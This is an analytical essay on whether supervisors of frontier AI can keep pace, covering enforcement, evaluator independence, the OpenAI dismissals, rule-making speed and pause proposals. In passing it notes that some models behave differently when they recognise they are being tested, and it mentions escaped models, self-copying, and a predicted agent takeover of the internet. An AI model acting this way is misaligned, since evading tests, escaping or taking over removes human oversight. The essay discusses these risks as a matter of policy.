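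### Enforcement since August 2026

No supervisor is publicly known to have fined a developer over a catastrophic AI risk. The European cases against OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest, but by early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public either. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows that a framework written by the developer can be hard to enforce.

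New York's law is not yet in force. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a grace period that rules out fines before 2027. A grace period is sensible for a new law with unfamiliar terms, but the maximum fine is about $20,000, which will hardly affect large developers even after the period ends.

### Independence in two directions

A supervisor or evaluator needs to be independent of both the companies it checks and the government in power. This means that companies can't change a finding by withholding money, access or future work, and ministers can't suppress a finding, order a different one or dismiss the person who made it. An evaluator can easily have one kind of independence without the other.

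China's state-affiliated evaluators don't depend on any single developer to survive. But CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry, and a company that expects a bad result can skip its voluntary tests. CAICT can still do careful technical work, and its results on coding models were unflattering to the industry. It seems unlikely, though, to publish a finding that would embarrass the government, such as that a model the state had promoted was unsafe.

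Institutes that rely on companies to grant access voluntarily are less independent of them. The British AI Security Institute has still published alarming results, including some on the hacking ability of OpenAI's models, so it isn't simply protecting its access. But a developer may be less bothered by a finding that its model is very capable than by a finding that it was careless about safeguards. The institute is also part of a government department, and a minister seeking investment from an AI company might prefer that it publish less criticism.

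The American centre has less protection from government. It has no permanent leader, so nobody there is well placed to refuse a request from the White House.

Legislators can protect an evaluator with a fixed term for its head, a duty to publish and income from a levy on the industry. These protections help only while the government respects them. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, before his term ended. Several evaluators with separate funding would be harder to silence than one.

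### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raises the question of how freely a company's staff can speak to an outside evaluator. On 9 October the company said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

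The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control information about its weights and security, and an employee can break a legitimate rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, the effect on METR may be similar. Evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations, for example that a test was rushed or that a team disagrees with the official conclusion. Employees who think they could be fired for such a conversation will refer METR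 to the company's lawyers.

California's whistleblower law, SB 53, might not have helped. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. Legislators could add evaluators that a supervisor has approved and that have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. Developers and evaluators could also agree in writing, before an evaluation begins, which subjects staff may discuss without asking permission. OpenAI would then have had a clear rule to enforce, and the researchers would have known what they could discuss.

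## Whether supervision can keep pace with AI

Many officials and researchers doubt that any supervisor can keep up with frontier AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. The abilities of frontier models change within months.
2. Governments need years to write rules, develop tests and recruit experts.
3. A supervisor that works from old rules and tests will miss new dangers.

If all three are true, supervision falls behind, and the gap widens whenever AI progress speeds up.

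### An old problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", and warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

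Legal scholars usually write about a narrower "pacing problem", which concerns speed. The best-known book on it is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Its theme is that technologies develop faster and faster without legislatures, agencies and courts speeding up to match.

Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but worsen Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would know even less about AI when they voted.

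The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that most existing law copes with most new technology, and that problems arise in particular places, such as where a rule covers too much or too little, or rests on an outdated assumption. The compute threshold has the last problem, since it assumes that dangerous abilities require a very large amount of training compute. On this view, finding the specific rules that have stopped working matters more than the complaint that law is slow.

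### The lag in dates

| Process | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | Powers begin, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | The same | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| China's national standard for generative AI | First draft, October 2023 | In force, November 2025 | 2 years 1 month |
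| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year |
| TC260's safety framework | Each September since 2024 | The following September | 1 year |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Draft, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's best model | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5 months |

The five years in the first row overstate the delay somewhat, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. But even counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the European Commission waited 44 months for its powers.

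The two later European dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin six days later, but the amendment postponed them by 16 months. It postponed the duties for regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, so European legislators can act within about eight months when enough of them want to. They acted quickly here mainly to give companies more time, although the amendment also banned "nudification" apps starting on 2 December 2026.

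A little arithmetic shows why the length of the delay matters. If some measure of ability doubles every d months, then over a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

G = 2^(L/d)

METR originally estimated that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that this trend accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which implies a doubling time of about five months. TC260 spent 25 months on a standard, and at the faster pace models would go from half-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in that time. Task length would grow about fivefold during a yearly revision and not quite double in the four months the CAC needed for its interim measures.

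### How fast the dangers change

There is good evidence that AI is advancing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

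In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider a future in which AI progress stalls, perhaps because energy and chips run short or because scaling up doesn't produce good research judgement. They think this is unlikely because none of their measurements has flattened so far. Supervisors would therefore be unwise to plan on a slowdown.

A better argument that supervision can keep pace is that supervisors don't have to follow every change in AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, and only some new abilities are dangerous. Hospitals, banks and ministries also take months or years to adopt a new system, so supervisors of those uses have more time than release dates suggest. The argument is weakest for hacking and for models that developers use internally, because a new ability can do damage there as soon as training ends.

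### Rules that don't need constant revision

A rule can stay useful for years if its drafters don't tie it to current technology. One way is to attach duties to what a model is able to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes how some companies specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached that point in biology, testers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. The rule can stay the same as new models are released, because only the test results change.

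The response to a bad test result can also be set in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers pause work when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should do this. The difficult part is agreeing on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" before a company has a valuable model that it wants to sell. The decision to pause also depends on the test, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

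Outcome-based rules avoid the test by stating what must not happen. In Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), a record of a panel discussion, Brian Tse of Concordia AI cites a Beijing rule that prohibits AI from writing medical prescriptions automatically. The rule applies equally to a chatbot from 2023 and to an agent not yet invented. The European duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is similarly broad, so the Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped models without waiting for a new law.

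But broad wording lets companies argue about what a rule requires, and a small supervisor may lose the argument. Outcome rules are also a poor fit for harms that arrive suddenly, since punishing a company after an epidemic would do little good. On the same panel, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said that some risks could reach an extreme scale before anyone could respond, and that these need methods that identify the danger in advance.

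China's filing test uses a closed list of 31 risks, which leaves out hacking ability. This omission is good evidence that old rules miss new dangers when they rely on a closed list, but it doesn't count against every kind of rule.

### Ways to make rules faster

Legislators can leave technical detail to a standards committee or a regulator, but this helps only if the committee finishes its work. The EU had tied its high-risk duties to standards that were not ready, and the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties as a result. China depends on the same kind of technical work. The Carnegie Endowment considers an effective system of evaluation critical to China's attempt to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation.

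Regulatory sandboxes do more to give regulators evidence than to help them act faster. Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that decides which patients an emergency department sees first. Officials could let three hospitals use it for six months, with a doctor checking each decision, and read the records before writing a permanent rule. They would learn what goes wrong while changes were still easy to make, which Collingridge thought governments rarely manage. The AI Act originally required every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026, and it exempts participants from its fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

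A sandbox is less suitable for a frontier model. The developer may replace the model before a six-month trial ends, and limiting a product to three hospitals does not limit the use of the same model elsewhere. Companies also volunteer for sandboxes, so the results may leave out the careless ones.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more radical change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators could pay market salaries and would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI companies. Officials would supervise the few private regulators and withdraw the licences of bad ones.

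The main danger is that companies would choose the least demanding regulator. Something similar happened with credit rating agencies, which the US government recognises and banks pay to rate their securities. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. Assigning regulators to AI companies at random would remove much of the regulators' incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that is supposed to make the scheme work.

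Governments can also act quickly without writing new rules. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were unavailable for weeks under American export controls and that OpenAI's rollout of GPT-5.6 was delayed. But export controls are a crude way to supervise AI, because they were designed to keep technology from foreign buyers and include no method for deciding whether a model is safe.

### AI tools for supervisors

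If AI makes developers faster, supervisors could use it too. An AI system could read agent logs, compare a company's safety framework with its test records, or run thousands of attacks on a new model overnight.

The results so far suggest that AI is less reliable at judging safety work than at doing well-defined tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match about half the labels on average and would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the best model's advantage over guessing is small and not very certain.

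Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the British institute's hardest hacking range, scored below chance. Greater general ability therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement about safety.

Anthropic's evidence is more encouraging but narrower. Its researchers picked 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models to propose the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the human choice only about 20% of the time. Such a tool could help an inspector notice a mistake,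 but an inspector who always followed its advice would often do worse.

A supervisor could reasonably let AI search logs and run tests but have people decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. It should also avoid relying on the developer's own model to review that developer.

Even excellent tools would speed up only part of the work. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that nobody has accelerated limit its overall speed. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

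1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose evaluating a new model takes ten weeks, four for testing and six for negotiating access, hearing the developer's side and reaching a decision. If AI makes the testing ten times faster, the evaluation still takes 6.4 weeks. Anthropic has met this limit, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The remaining six weeks include the developer's right to be heard, which a supervisor should not automate away.

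### Staff, pay and information

A supervisor with modern powers can still be too slow to use them. The European AI Office had only a small enforcement unit when its powers took effect in August 2026. If the EU had passed the AI Act two years earlier, the Office would have faced the same shortage of staff sooner.

Pay is probably the easiest part to fix. Adding €200,000 a year to the salaries of 100 specialists would cost €20 million, much less than the £66 million a year that Britain spends on its institute. Civil service pay scales, and the resentment that exceptions cause among colleagues, are more often the obstacle than the total cost. Higher salaries would not remove conflicts of interest, because many of the best candidates hold shares in a developer or have recently worked for one.

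Lack of information also limits supervision. The Medicare case showed that a reporting deadline helps little until the company searches its logs. Even a supervisor with 500 experts would not know about a dangerous internal model that nobody had to report.

### Faster rules and premature rules

In September 2026, China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI was outpacing laws, ethical standards and governance mechanisms, according to China Daily. He called for faster legislation on AI research, development, application and oversight, and for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. Legislating on research would be a change, because China's current rules for chatbots exempt models that the public can't use.

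Faster legislation might not speed up action on frontier risks. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) notes that Chen listed six principal risks, including threats to the security of the political regime. A ministry that got its law quickly might use it mainly against rumours and foreign espionage.

Other people worry more about bad rules than late ones. The EU's experience partly supports them, because legislators had to add general-purpose models to the 2021 proposal, and companies then spent years preparing for high-risk duties that the EU postponed at the last moment. The CAC's experience points the other way, since it dropped its unworkable accuracy requirement within three months, and a premature rule does much less harm if regulators can correct it that quickly.

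This suggests writing rules with an expiry date or a mandatory review date. Companies would reasonably complain about uncertainty, but a fixed review date is more predictable than an emergency amendment six days before a deadline.

### Slowing development instead

Supervision could also keep pace if developers slowed down. In an Anthropic essay of 4 June 2026, Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that institutions and safety research could catch up. They did not propose that Anthropic stop alone, which they thought would only change who led. Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

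The idea gained support quickly. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says that the signatories want the ability to slow down, not a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

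In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws also wrote that AI's advances would probably outpace government action. The admission is striking because the sponsors have the most reason to say that their laws are enough. They asked the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. In Congress, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would place a moratorium on data centres "to give democracy a chance to catch up", as quoted in a hostile opinion piece in The Washington Times.

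No formal pause followed the July statement, according to the Center for American Progress. Favaro and Clark explain that a pause would be difficult because several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms control treaties have solved comparable problems, but only after decades of building trust and developing inspection methods.

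The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and seeking an international agreement afterwards. It argues that this would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. That might be true for developers that copy American models, but less so for those doing original research.

Critics doubt both the need for a slowdown in AI development and Anthropic's motive for calling for one. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years of progress after earlier warnings brought neither extinction nor mass unemployment, with the American jobless rate at 4.3%. The failed predictions are a fair reason to be cautious about new ones, but employment figures are weak evidence of whether engineers can control a model that improves itself. Nolan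 (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, observes that the call came as Anthropic prepared to go public. A slowdown could protect a company that was already ahead, though it would also limit what that company could promise its investors.

More fundamentally, a slowdown needs supervision to work. Supervisors have to look inside data centres, count computations and question engineers, which few can do today. A pause would also help only if governments used the time. Under its current plans, the European AI Office would gain about 40 staff during a year-long pause, and TC260 would publish one more framework.

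### China's objections

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a long essay that called for a global slowdown and predicted that, without one, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. The essay also called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

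Chinese suspicion is understandable, because an official in Beijing could read the essay as a request to slow down while American companies kept the better chips. Amodei would answer that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and that the United States needs its advantage. Whatever its merits, that argument is a poor way to open treaty negotiations. The US government was not offering to slow down either. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

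Some Chinese experts object on principle to slowing AI development. On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. His position leaves room for agreement on stopping a model that fails a specific test, which is narrower than a general slowdown but easier to verify.

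China also launched its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the EU, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). China and the United States began a direct dialogue on AI in May 2026, and AI talks were still on the agenda after Xi and Trump met in September, according to Concordia AI.

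### Signs that a supervisor is keeping up

A useful test of whether supervision can keep pace with AI would be how long a supervisor takes to do its main jobs, and whether those times are getting shorter. Comparing the date of a law with the date of a model is less useful and cannot settle the question.

| What to measure | Sign of keeping up | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new ability to a test for it | Shorter than the time between major models | The British institute had a harder hacking range within eight months of a model first completing its earlier one |
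| Time from a bad test result to a binding requirement | Weeks for urgent risks | No public case anywhere |
| Time from an incident to the supervisor's knowledge of it | Days, and not through a company's blog | 83 days until OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach |
| Share of major updates that someone retests | Close to all of them for frontier models | China's regulator recorded one change to 1,245 filed services in two months |
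| Room left in the tests | The best model is still well below the maximum | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest British range in every completed run |

The British institute is the fastest at testing. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November 2026 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the institute published its hacking test results two weeks later. But the institute can't require anything of OpenAI, so its speed doesn't show that supervision as a whole is keeping pace with AI. The European Commission has strong powers, but there is little public evidence so far of its own testing.

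Tests in other fields become outdated too. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, describes METR's older measure of task length as mostly saturated, or too easy for the best models. A supervisor should therefore have the next test ready before the current one stops being useful. If it starts developing a new test only when a model reaches the maximum score, it will have no good measurement during the months when it most needs one.

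Supervisors could also publish forecasts and let outsiders score them. Before each major release, a supervisor would estimate how likely the new model was to complete a certain attack or copy itself to another computer. One surprise, such as the British institute's over its hardest range, proves little. But a supervisor that repeatedly underestimated progress would know that its plans for staff and tests were also too slow.
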